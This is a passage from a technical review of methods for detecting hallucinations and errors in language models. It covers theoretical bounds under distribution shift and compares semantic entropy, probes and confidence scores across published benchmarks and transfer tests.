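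Suppose the detector in the two-topic example rejects every chemistry answer and accepts every geography answer. In training, it wrongly accepts 10 answers and wrongly rejects 50, a source error of 30%. Half the questions are still about chemistry after the swap, so the divergence is 0. A detector that uses only the topic can follow four rules: reject nothing, everything, only chemistry or only geography. Rejecting nothing has the lowest combined error, 30% before the swap and 30% after it, so λ, the only term that reflects the change, is 0.60. The bound is therefore 0.30 + 0 + 0.60, or 90%, and the actual target error is 70%.

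Calculating that λ required knowing how many answers were wrong after the swap, which a user without target labels can't know. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they assumed λ was negligible. This was reasonable because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. Experiments are needed to show whether language models have an equally general sign of error.

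The bound is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for calculating error rates. The full theorem adds a term for the error in estimating the divergence from a finite sample. For a linear probe with 4,096 weights and ten million unlabelled answers from each distribution, that term alone is about 0.47 at 95% confidence. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) describe such bounds as usually vacuous in real settings in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. One reason is that the bounds must hold for every classifier in the class, even though the user cares about only one.

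The theory also gives a reason to collect labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues extended their bound to training on a mixture of source and target examples. With settings close to those of their review data, once about 3,130 labelled target examples are available, the extended bound is lowest when training ignores the source, however many source examples there are.

A better learning method cannot remove the need for assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that no method using labelled source data and unlabelled target data is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift, where each input keeps the same risk of error, combined with only one of a small divergence or a small λ.

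One of their examples puts the inputs on a line. If we apply it to error detection, the training answers sit at odd-numbered positions and are all correct, while the answers the detector meets in use sit at even-numbered positions and are all wrong. No position changes its label, so this counts as covariate shift, and the two sets are so finely interleaved that their divergence is tiny. But a detector that divides the line at a single point, and has learned to accept all the training answers, will accept nearly all the wrong ones. The same paper examines a popular remedy, which is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target data. Some pairs of tasks look identical in the available data, yet this reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

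### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

A user without labels for the new data needs assumptions about how the data has shifted to determine how often the model is now wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers in general in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and of the target inputs, the user can determine the target accuracy only if those assumptions leave a single possible relation between target inputs and labels.

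Suppose that chemistry rises from 50% to 60% of the questions in the two-topic example. Three explanations fit this observation equally well.

| What changed | Model's error rate in use |
|---|---|
| Only the mix of questions | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34% |
| Only the overall error rate | 51% |
| The mix, and the topics' error rates swapped | 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% |

The 51% comes from the label-shift assumption that wrong answers and right answers each look as they did in training. There, 83% of the wrong answers and 36% of the right ones were to chemistry questions. If those shares stay the same, chemistry can make up 60% of all answers only when 51% of the answers are wrong. More unlabelled questions would confirm the 60% but would not show which explanation is right. Garg and colleagues conclude that any method of estimating accuracy depends on an assumption, stated or unstated,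 about the shift.

Average Thresholded Confidence works well when its assumption roughly holds. It uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it equals the classifier's error rate. If a classifier is wrong on 20% of the source data and 20% of its predictions there have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 35% of its predictions on new data fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 35%.

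Garg and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers. For natural shifts in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best version's estimates of accuracy were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. The average gap rose to between 7 and 18 points on four datasets where the new images showed kinds of object missing from training, though within the same broad categories. New kinds of question pose a similar problem for error detectors.

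The method tends to overestimate accuracy, which these averages don't show. Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on 11 image benchmarks. When classifiers trained to hide the difference between source and target are excluded, it overestimated accuracy in 70% of the shifts, by an average of 8 points. With all the existing methods they tested, the gap between estimated and true accuracy tended to grow as true accuracy fell.

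Their alternative is to train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. They assume that the original's error increases no more under the true labels than it would if the critic's labels were correct. On the same shifts, the resulting limit on the error held in 99% to 100% of cases, but it was on average 15 to 28 points away from the true error.

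The topic swap violates their assumption. The questions look the same before and after the swap, so a critic that reads only the topic must disagree equally often in both periods. Yet the detector's error rises from 30% to 70%. Even a perfect estimate of the model's accuracy would not reveal this rise, because the model is wrong 30% of the time in both periods.

### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

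Most unsupervised detectors apply the reasoning of the Lionel Messi example to whole answers instead of single tokens. Probability should concentrate on an answer the model has learned and spread out otherwise. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compares right answers to Tolstoy's happy families, which are all alike.

But a model can also put most of its probability on a false answer. Kalai and colleagues show that a model must make errors on questions with one correct answer if it cannot reliably distinguish that answer from the alternatives. Their argument does not require the errors to vary.

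Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 98% of the time and a wrong answer 2% of the time. To another question, it gives a popular misconception 98% of the time and the right answer 2% of the time. The semantic entropy is 0.10 nats for both. Any other score computed from the answer distribution alone must also be equal for the two questions, because the probabilities are the same and the score does not take into account which answer is right. Sampling a thousand answers instead of ten would only estimate those probabilities more precisely. This argument does not apply to an accuracy probe or to P(True), which use more than the distribution.

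Repeated errors therefore put a ceiling on AUROC. Let r be the share of wrong answers that the model gives every time. A detector based on disagreement gives them its lowest possible score, so each can at best tie with a right answer, which counts as half a pair. Even if all the other wrong answers outscore every right one,

AUROC ≤ (1 − r) + r/2 = 1 − r/2

If 40% of the errors are of this kind, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.80. The value of r has to come from experiments.

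*SAC3* (2023) also describes the opposite failure, in which the model's original answer is right but later samples contradict it, causing a false alarm. It concludes that self-consistency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for establishing truth.

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, give a more general limit. It uses mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. If a share p of the answers is right, then

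|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p)))

When half the answers are right and the mutual information is 0.005 nats, the AUROC must lie between 0.40 and 0.60. Srey and colleagues also prove that entropy can carry almost no information about correctness. They imagine a model choosing between a right and a wrong answer that differ at one crucial point and then continue in the same routine way, so both have the same entropy.

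Experiments by Srey and colleagues show that the relation between token entropy and correctness can also change direction. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 on general trivia but 0.34 on questions about little-known people and things, where right answers tended to have higher entropy. On the same obscure questions, it reached 0.87 with another small model, Ministral 3. Srey and colleagues then used marked answers to fit a small network that converts each entropy value into a probability of being right. Such a conversion can correct a score's direction but cannot add information the score lacks, and it raised Qwen3's AUROC on the obscure questions from 0.34 to 0.63, about what reversing the ranking would achieve.

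A better formula may also add little to detectors based on repeated answers. Xue and colleagues note that semantic entropy and several related scores all use the same table, which records how strongly each sampled answer supports each of the others. They estimated the best result any formula could get from this table by training a neural network on tables from answers marked right or wrong. The best existing scores came close to that estimate. Adding comparisons with a second model's answers improved the best achievable result, sometimes even when the second model was weaker.

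Repeated replies also leave the overall error rate undetermined. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers a language model that classifies cases as "yes" or "no" when nobody knows the true labels. Without restrictions on how the model errs, any true share of "yes" cases from 0% to 100% is compatible with its replies, however often the user repeats the prompt. Assuming that true "yes" cases tend to receive more "yes" replies doesn't narrow this range, but using scores calibrated against outside evidence does.

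### Learning from true statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether detection would be possible with unlimited time and data. Their formal model has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements true in it. The detector doesn't know which world is real. It reads true statements from the real world one at a time, in whatever order an adversary chooses, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a statement belongs to any given world and whether the language model would produce it. After each statement, it guesses whether the language model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its guesses are right.

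Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can learn to spot errors from true statements alone exactly when a learner could use the same statements to work out which world, from a list of possible worlds, is the real one. Dana Angluin found the condition for solving this second problem in 1980. Each world on the list must have a finite set of true statements that are not all true in any smaller world on the list, meaning a world whose truths are only some of the first world's. Few collections of worlds satisfy this condition.

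A simple collection that fails this condition has one world where every statement on an endless list is true, and others where exactly one statement is false. Suppose the model asserts the entire list. An adversary can hold back one statement until the detector guesses that it is false, then reveal that it is true, wait for the detector to change its mind, and hold back another. Every statement turns out to be true, but the detector never settles on that answer.

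The result changes if the detector also receives labelled errors. It now reads every possible statement, each correctly marked true or false. It can start by guessing that the model makes no errors, and change its answer if it meets a statement marked false that the model would produce. If such a statement exists, it will appear after a finite number of steps. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this strategy works for every countable collection of worlds, and conclude that labelled errors are essential for detection.

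The theorems do not fully justify this conclusion for practical detectors. The successful strategy only looks statements up and never predicts whether an unmarked one is false, so it gives no reason to expect a probe trained on trivia to work on chemistry. The negative result does not directly cover semantic entropy, because the formal detector can learn whether the model would produce a statement but not how often. The negative result also counts a single falsehood in an endless list as a failure, whereas a user wants to know which answers are probably wrong.

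Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications, such as error-free data and unlimited computation, make the negative result more convincing, since real detectors have neither. The same simplifications weaken the positive result. The paper leaves open how many labelled errors a detector needs, whether it would still work if some labels were wrong, and whether it would be easier to detect only a high rate of falsehoods.

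Later work suggests that mistakes in the data can prevent a learner from identifying which world is real. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider worlds that each contain exactly one false statement. A learner given only true statements can eventually find the false one, because that statement never appears in the data. If the data may contain one mistake, the false statement can appear among the true ones, and no learner can reliably find it.

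They also study a weaker kind of label, which indicates that one statement in a pair is true and the other false, but not which is which. If the possible worlds include one where the truth value of every statement is reversed, these labels fit both that world and the original, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The same ambiguity leaves the direction of a CCS probe undetermined.

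## Comparisons on the same questions

Theory doesn't settle whether labels help in practice, because that depends on what a model's errors look like. Researchers have therefore tested detectors that use labelled mistakes and detectors that don't on the same answers. Their results disagree, sometimes about the same method on the same questions. Most of these comparisons test a supervised detector on questions from the same collection as its training data, where it should do best.

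### Results from 2024

Farquhar and colleagues used five collections of questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (questions typed into Google) and SVAMP (primary-school arithmetic word problems). They took 400 training questions and 400 test questions from each. The six models were three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two sizes of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. They had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and answered in single sentences. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and collection.

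| Detector | Answers marked right or wrong | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) with solved examples | Up to 20 | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | None | 0.691 |
| Accuracy probe | 400 | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was also steady, averaging between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The probe did worse when trained on questions from one of the other four collections. Farquhar and colleagues plot this drop but don't give its size in the text.

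Farquhar and colleagues also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy beat a probe that could also have caught repeated errors. Its average AUROC of 0.790 gives some support to this. If the ten sampled answers agree in meaning for a share r of the wrong answers, AUROC can't exceed 1 − r/2, so r was at most 42%. However, they withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions, partly to induce confabulations, so the share of errors that are confabulations could be different when a model has a text to consult.

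The comparison with the probe is weaker evidence, because the probe had few training examples and used only the final hidden state. Its worse performance doesn't show that the hidden states lack information about errors.

In the same year, Orgad and colleagues gave their probes better conditions, with up to 10,000 training answers per collection and a choice of layers and tokens. The table shows results for two of their four models on three of their ten collections. Winobias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to interpret pronouns. The first row gives the best result from P(True) and from scores based on logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities.

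| AUROC | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA | Mistral 7B: Winobias | Mistral 7B: maths | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B: Winobias | Llama 3 8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score without a probe | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

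The probe at the exact answer does best in every comparison, but the choice of token can change which method does best. With Mistral on TriviaQA and Llama 3 on maths, a probe at the last token does worse than a logit score that needs no labels. The probe at the end of the question, which cannot depend on the answer, still reached 0.76 with Mistral on TriviaQA.

Orgad and colleagues did not include semantic entropy in this comparison, so these results don't directly contradict those of Farquhar and colleagues. Their search for the exact answer also began with the reference answer, which gave their probes an advantage.

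### Long answers and mathematics

People often ask chatbots for answers several paragraphs long, which mix true and false statements. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each token of such answers. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an invented entity has a clear start and end in the text.

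Obeso and colleagues trained probes on about 25,000 answers from five models. Most of the answers were long, but some were short trivia answers. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, found the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and marked each entity as supported or not. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. They tested a linear probe and a LoRA probe, which also trains small additions to the layers below it. These additions can change what the model writes.

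LongFact contains requests for long factual answers, HealthBench contains medical requests, and MATH contains mathematics problems. The third column of the table gives the better of two token-probability scores, perplexity and token entropy.

| Test | Llama model | Token probabilities | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
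| LongFact | 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long answers, both probes beat every unsupervised score by a wide margin. Results on short answers are mixed. With the 8-billion-parameter model, token entropy beats the linear probe on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy slightly beats the linear probe on MATH (0.852 against 0.845).

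The probes were trained on invented entities and wrong trivia answers, with no mathematics, yet on MATH they ranked worked solutions about as well as semantic entropy or better. However, a solution's score is the highest score among its tokens, so longer solutions have more chances of a high score. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, length alone would raise the AUROC.

Obeso and colleagues also compared training on short and long answers. Probes trained only on trivia were about 0.10 AUROC behind on long answers, while those trained only on long answers were less than 0.05 behind on trivia. In another test, a model with a LoRA probe processed text written by a different model. The AUROC typically changed by only 0.02 to 0.04. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be recoverable from the text, without the hidden states of the model that wrote it.

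Detectors with a high AUROC still missed many errors. On LongFact with the 70-billion-parameter model, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated entities and semantic entropy caught 39%, with thresholds set so that each wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities. On SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions, the same model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping an answer when a token's score passed a threshold raised the accuracy of the remaining answers. But Obeso and colleagues report that reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they consider this impractical for real use.

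### Benchmarks from 2026

The OpenHalDet benchmark of Li and colleagues covers a wider range of tasks, with 17 collections that include summaries, computer programs and questions in many languages. It uses 60% of the answers in each collection for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, and every method based on repeated answers used the same five samples.

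The table shows the average AUROC over four models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. SAPLMA and MIND are small neural networks that take hidden states as input. Li and colleagues list MIND as unsupervised in their overview, but according to their implementation notes they trained it on answers marked right or wrong, so it counts as supervised here. Self-evaluation is P(True) without solved examples.

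| Task | SAPLMA (supervised) | MIND (supervised) | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Science | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
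| Programming | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Many languages | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The supervised detectors lead clearly on question answering and science. On mathematics and programming, self-evaluation does as well without any labels.

Li and colleagues instead emphasise that access to hidden states does not guarantee better detection. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, methods that use hidden states averaged 0.66 across all tasks, no better than methods that use only text. But that average combines supervised and unsupervised methods. Among the methods that use hidden states, MIND scored 0.75 and CCS 0.57.

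Some of the figures rest on very few answers. The 17 results for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts, are all multiples of 1/128, as expected if each result came from 64 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, with ties counting as half. If so, the test had at most eight right answers or at most eight wrong ones. SAPLMA scored 0.95 there and MIND 0.58, a gap that could easily be due to chance. None of the more than 500 figures in the benchmark's summary by task is below 0.50, although some of the weakest detectors should fall below that by chance. Li and colleagues may have reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong way round, which would make those detectors look better than they are.

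Semantic entropy did much worse here than in 2024, partly, it seems, because of how Li and colleagues implemented it. On mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.51, while a simple measure of word overlap between the same samples scored 0.75, so the samples contained useful information that semantic entropy did not capture. The clustering depended on whether entire worked solutions entailed each other, and two correct solutions that take different steps may not. Li and colleagues also weight each sample by its likelihood. If they did not adjust the likelihoods for length, a difference of 10 nats would give one solution about 22,000 times the weight of another, and the entropy would be close to 0 whatever the other samples contained.

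*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 methods in 80 experiments, using eight collections and ten models. Six are open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and four are GPT models from OpenAI. The paper's own method, the Calibrated Entropy Score, uses the average and the maximum token entropy of a single answer. It converts each to a percentile of the token entropies in a reference set of answers, then takes the geometric mean of the two percentiles. The reference set consists of answers marked right or, in the unsupervised version, all answers. The median AUROC was 0.65 for both versions.

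This unsupervised score did not differ significantly from semantic entropy or from a supervised method called embedding regression, which had a median of 0.67. It beat semantic entropy in 72% of the experiments but embedding regression in only 44%. In a direct comparison of those two methods on the six open models, embedding regression had the higher AUROC in 36 of 48 experiments and averaged 0.66, against 0.62 for semantic entropy.

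The name "embedding regression" also refers to two methods. Farquhar and colleagues use it for their accuracy probe, which takes as input a hidden state of the model that wrote the answer. Villani and colleagues appear to use a separate small model that converts text into 384 numbers, which would explain how they ran the method on GPT models. Their result therefore provides little evidence about probes on hidden states.

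The GPT results test an earlier prediction. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size and suggested that it might become more competitive in very capable models. In Villani and colleagues' experiments, P(True) averaged 0.51 on each of the two Llama 2 models, close to guessing. On GPT-4.1, it averaged 0.66, ahead of semantic entropy at 0.56. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the ranking could be different again on those models.

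### Why the results disagree

Farquhar and colleagues and Villani and colleagues both tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, and five of their collections have the same names. Semantic entropy averaged about 0.8 for these models in the earlier paper, but 0.63 for each model in the later one. The supervised methods work differently in the two papers but averaged 0.69 in both, over all 30 combinations in the earlier paper and over these ten in the later one. The papers' results therefore differ mainly in how well semantic entropy worked.

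Several differences in procedure could contribute. Farquhar and colleagues clustered answers with GPT-3.5, which they chose after comparing several models with human judgments, while Villani and colleagues used DeBERTa, a much smaller model. Villani and colleagues also put five solved examples in each prompt. Their version of SQuAD includes unanswerable questions, which Farquhar and colleagues excluded. The published averages don't show how much each difference contributed, if at all.

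**Number of labels.** The supervised detectors that won by the widest margins had thousands of training examples, while the probe of Farquhar and colleagues had 400. OpenHalDet tested detectors on both small and large datasets. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, which leaves about 98 for training and about 33 for testing. On it, with Qwen3-8B, self-evaluation scored 0.75, SAPLMA 0.64 and MIND 0.59. On TriviaQA, with the same model and far more training data, self-evaluation scored 0.78, SAPLMA 0.85 and MIND 0.90. This is weak evidence that trained detectors do better with more training data, because the HumanEval test set is small and the tasks differ in other ways, but such an effect is likely on general grounds.

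**Layer and token.** The evidence is stronger here because Orgad and colleagues changed the token while keeping the model and questions the same. With Mistral on TriviaQA, the choice of token changed the AUROC by more than the gap Farquhar and colleagues found between the probe and semantic entropy. However, a probe doesn't always need the exact answer token. Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole answer by default, and SAPLMA still did well on question answering.

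**Answer length.** Obeso and colleagues found that, for the 8-billion-parameter model, the linear probe's lead over semantic entropy grows from 0.01 on TriviaQA's short answers to 0.13 on LongFact's long ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the lead is already 0.14 on TriviaQA and grows only to 0.15 on LongFact. Length can therefore explain why supervised detectors win on long answers with the smaller model, but not why they win with the larger one.

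**Type of error.** Unsupervised detectors should fall further behind supervised ones where models repeat their mistakes. One test is TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite popular misconceptions. With Qwen3-8B in OpenHalDet, the best unsupervised score on TriviaQA was 0.84 and the best supervised score was 0.90. On TruthfulQA, the best scores were 0.67 and 0.86, a gap about three times as large. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so the test part is small, but the gap widened as the ceiling on disagreement predicts.

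**Judging.** Every comparison relies on a program to mark the answers, and its mistakes push AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and b the share of answers marked right that really are wrong. If the marking mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score,

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.85 appears as 0.78. Studies with different judges can therefore report different figures for equally good detectors.

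The judge's mistakes can also raise a supervised detector's measured performance, because the same judge usually marks both the training and the test answers. Obeso and colleagues tested their judge by inserting known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If it made mistakes at those rates on the models' answers, and the mistakes were unrelated to the detector's scores, even a perfect detector could not reach a measured performance above about 0.82, whatever the share of hallucinated entities. Yet the LoRA probe reached 0.90 on LongFact with the 70-billion-parameter model. Either the judge was more accurate on the models' own answers, or the probe had learned to predict some of the judge's mistakes. The second explanation is plausible because Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated whenever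 the search found too little information about it. A probe that recognises obscure names would get credit for flagging them, even when they are real.

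## Tests on questions unlike the training data

To find out whether a supervised detector works on unfamiliar questions, researchers fit it to answers from one dataset and test it on answers from another. The result of such a transfer test means little by itself, because some datasets are harder for every detector. An AUROC of 0.65 is poor if a detector fitted to the second dataset would get 0.95, but good if that detector would get only 0.68. One way to express this is the share of above-chance performance that the transferred detector keeps:

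share kept = (AUROC of the transferred detector − 0.5) / (AUROC of a detector fitted to the second dataset − 0.5)

The share is 33% in the first case and 83% in the second.

Comparing the transferred detector with an unsupervised score on the second dataset is also useful. If the unsupervised score does as well, the user has gained nothing from collecting labelled mistakes on the first dataset. Few papers report both comparisons, and some report neither.

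### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained two versions of P(IK), their predictor of whether a model can answer a question, on a 52-billion-parameter model. They trained one version only on trivia and the other on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of completing short stories. Neither training set included GSM8K, a collection of primary-school mathematics word problems.

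| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia version's above-chance performance was 88% of the four-task version's on arithmetic, 49% on Python and 30% on LAMBADA.

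On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia ranked questions well but gave poor probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that its probabilities of success on new tasks were mostly too low, which need not affect the ranking. A modest number of arithmetic answers marked right or wrong would be enough to correct the probabilities.

The trivia version did poorly on both measures on LAMBADA, where it gave uniformly low probabilities. Its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every question a 50% chance. If a model knew half the answers and a predictor gave every question a 10% chance of success, the Brier score would be 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.41. Rescaling could bring such probabilities closer to the truth on average, but it could not improve its AUROC of 0.606.

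The Brier scores on GSM8K overstate how well the predictor performs. The model failed most of these problems and the predictor gave them low probabilities of success, so easily predicted failures dominate the score. Training on the three extra tasks raised the AUROC on GSM8K, although none of them contained such problems. It also changed the predictor from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so users can't assume that a detector will be underconfident on new kinds of question.

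### Whether training helps on new questions

Orgad and colleagues compared probes transferred to new datasets with a score that needs no labels. They trained probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, film roles, mathematics and film-review sentiment, and tested them on the other nine. With Mistral-7b-instruct, most results were above 0.5, which might suggest that hidden states contain a general sign of error.

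Orgad and colleagues used the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC as their measure, which can never fall below 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 ranks most pairs of correct and incorrect answers the wrong way round and would mislead a user, but this measure gives it 0.7. Chance also raises the measure. If the AUROCs of useless probes vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, their average on this measure is 0.54. Orgad and colleagues chose it to include cases where a signal reverses between datasets. That is reasonable for testing whether hidden states contain information about errors, but not for testing whether a detector would work in practice.

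Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the result of their best logit score, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, from the probes' results. The probes rarely did better than this score, even though the researchers had chosen the best token and layer for each test dataset, which a user without labels could not do. The probes may still have used different information from the logit score, but in most cases a user would have gained little or nothing from training a probe.

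The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills. Probes transferred between datasets of factual recall, such as trivia and film roles, and between datasets of common-sense reasoning. Probes trained on trivia also transferred somewhat to mathematics, for reasons Orgad and colleagues could not explain.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found more transfer between factual datasets. They trained probes on trivia for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. They compared the probes with an assessor, a classifier that learns from the same marked answers but reads only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate model. An assessor can learn which kinds of question are hard, but has no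 access to the answering model's hidden states. In a third method, which needs no labels, the model states its own confidence. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
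| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor was slightly better on trivia, but the probe was better on every new dataset except GSM8K, where neither did much better than guessing. An in-distribution test alone would have favoured the assessor, even though the probe generalised better.

Stated confidence is a weak baseline on most of these datasets, so beating it is weaker evidence for the probe than beating Orgad and colleagues' logit score would be. With Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence even beat the probe on both mathematics datasets, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84 on simple arithmetic and 0.60 against 0.50 on GSM8K.

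The results on arithmetic and GSM8K suggest that the subject of a question is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer to it. Both datasets are mathematics, but the arithmetic dataset contains questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", while GSM8K problems take several steps. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, so the hidden states for these problems do contain usable information. Probes trained on trivia stayed near chance on GSM8K however many questions they were trained on, and training on 2,560 trivia questions generally worked as well as training on 48,540.

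### Detectors that fall to chance

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, report some of the worst transfer results. They used RAGTruth, in which language models answer questions, summarise news and describe businesses using only information in the prompt. They also used SQuAD, with its Wikipedia passages included. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 2 7B. The last detector uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into parts that are easier to interpret.

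| Detector | Trained and tested on RAGTruth | Trained and tested on SQuAD | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD, tested on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Logistic regression's score fell from 0.80 on the dataset it was trained on to 0.51 on SQuAD. This drop overstates the effect of changing datasets, because SQuAD is harder and even logistic regression trained on it scored only 0.69. The fair comparison is between 0.69 and 0.51, which means the detector lost more than nine tenths of its above-chance performance by being trained on a different dataset.

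These figures may also exaggerate the failure because the AUROCs seem to have been calculated from yes-or-no verdicts rather than varied scores. When the sparse-autoencoder classifier moved from SQuAD to RAGTruth, it flagged every answer as a hallucination and its AUROC was exactly 0.5000. Identical verdicts always produce that value, but varied scores rarely do. Many of the paper's other AUROCs equal the average of the detector's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, as they would if calculated from verdicts.

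A detector can rank new answers well and still give them all the same verdict. Suppose every wrong answer in a new dataset scores above 0.8 and every right answer scores between 0.6 and 0.7. The AUROC calculated from the scores is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every answer as wrong, and an AUROC calculated from those verdicts is 0.5. Some of the apparent loss of ranking ability could therefore come from thresholds that did not suit the new data.

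Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on the others. With Llama 2 7B, logistic regression scored 0.45 to 0.56 on new tasks, but it was only slightly above chance even on the task it was trained on, at 0.56 to 0.60. Some detectors for Llama 3 8B transferred better. A random forest trained on question answering scored 0.74 on that task. Random forests trained on describing businesses and on summarising scored 0.63 and 0.61 on question answering, keeping about half of the above-chance performance.

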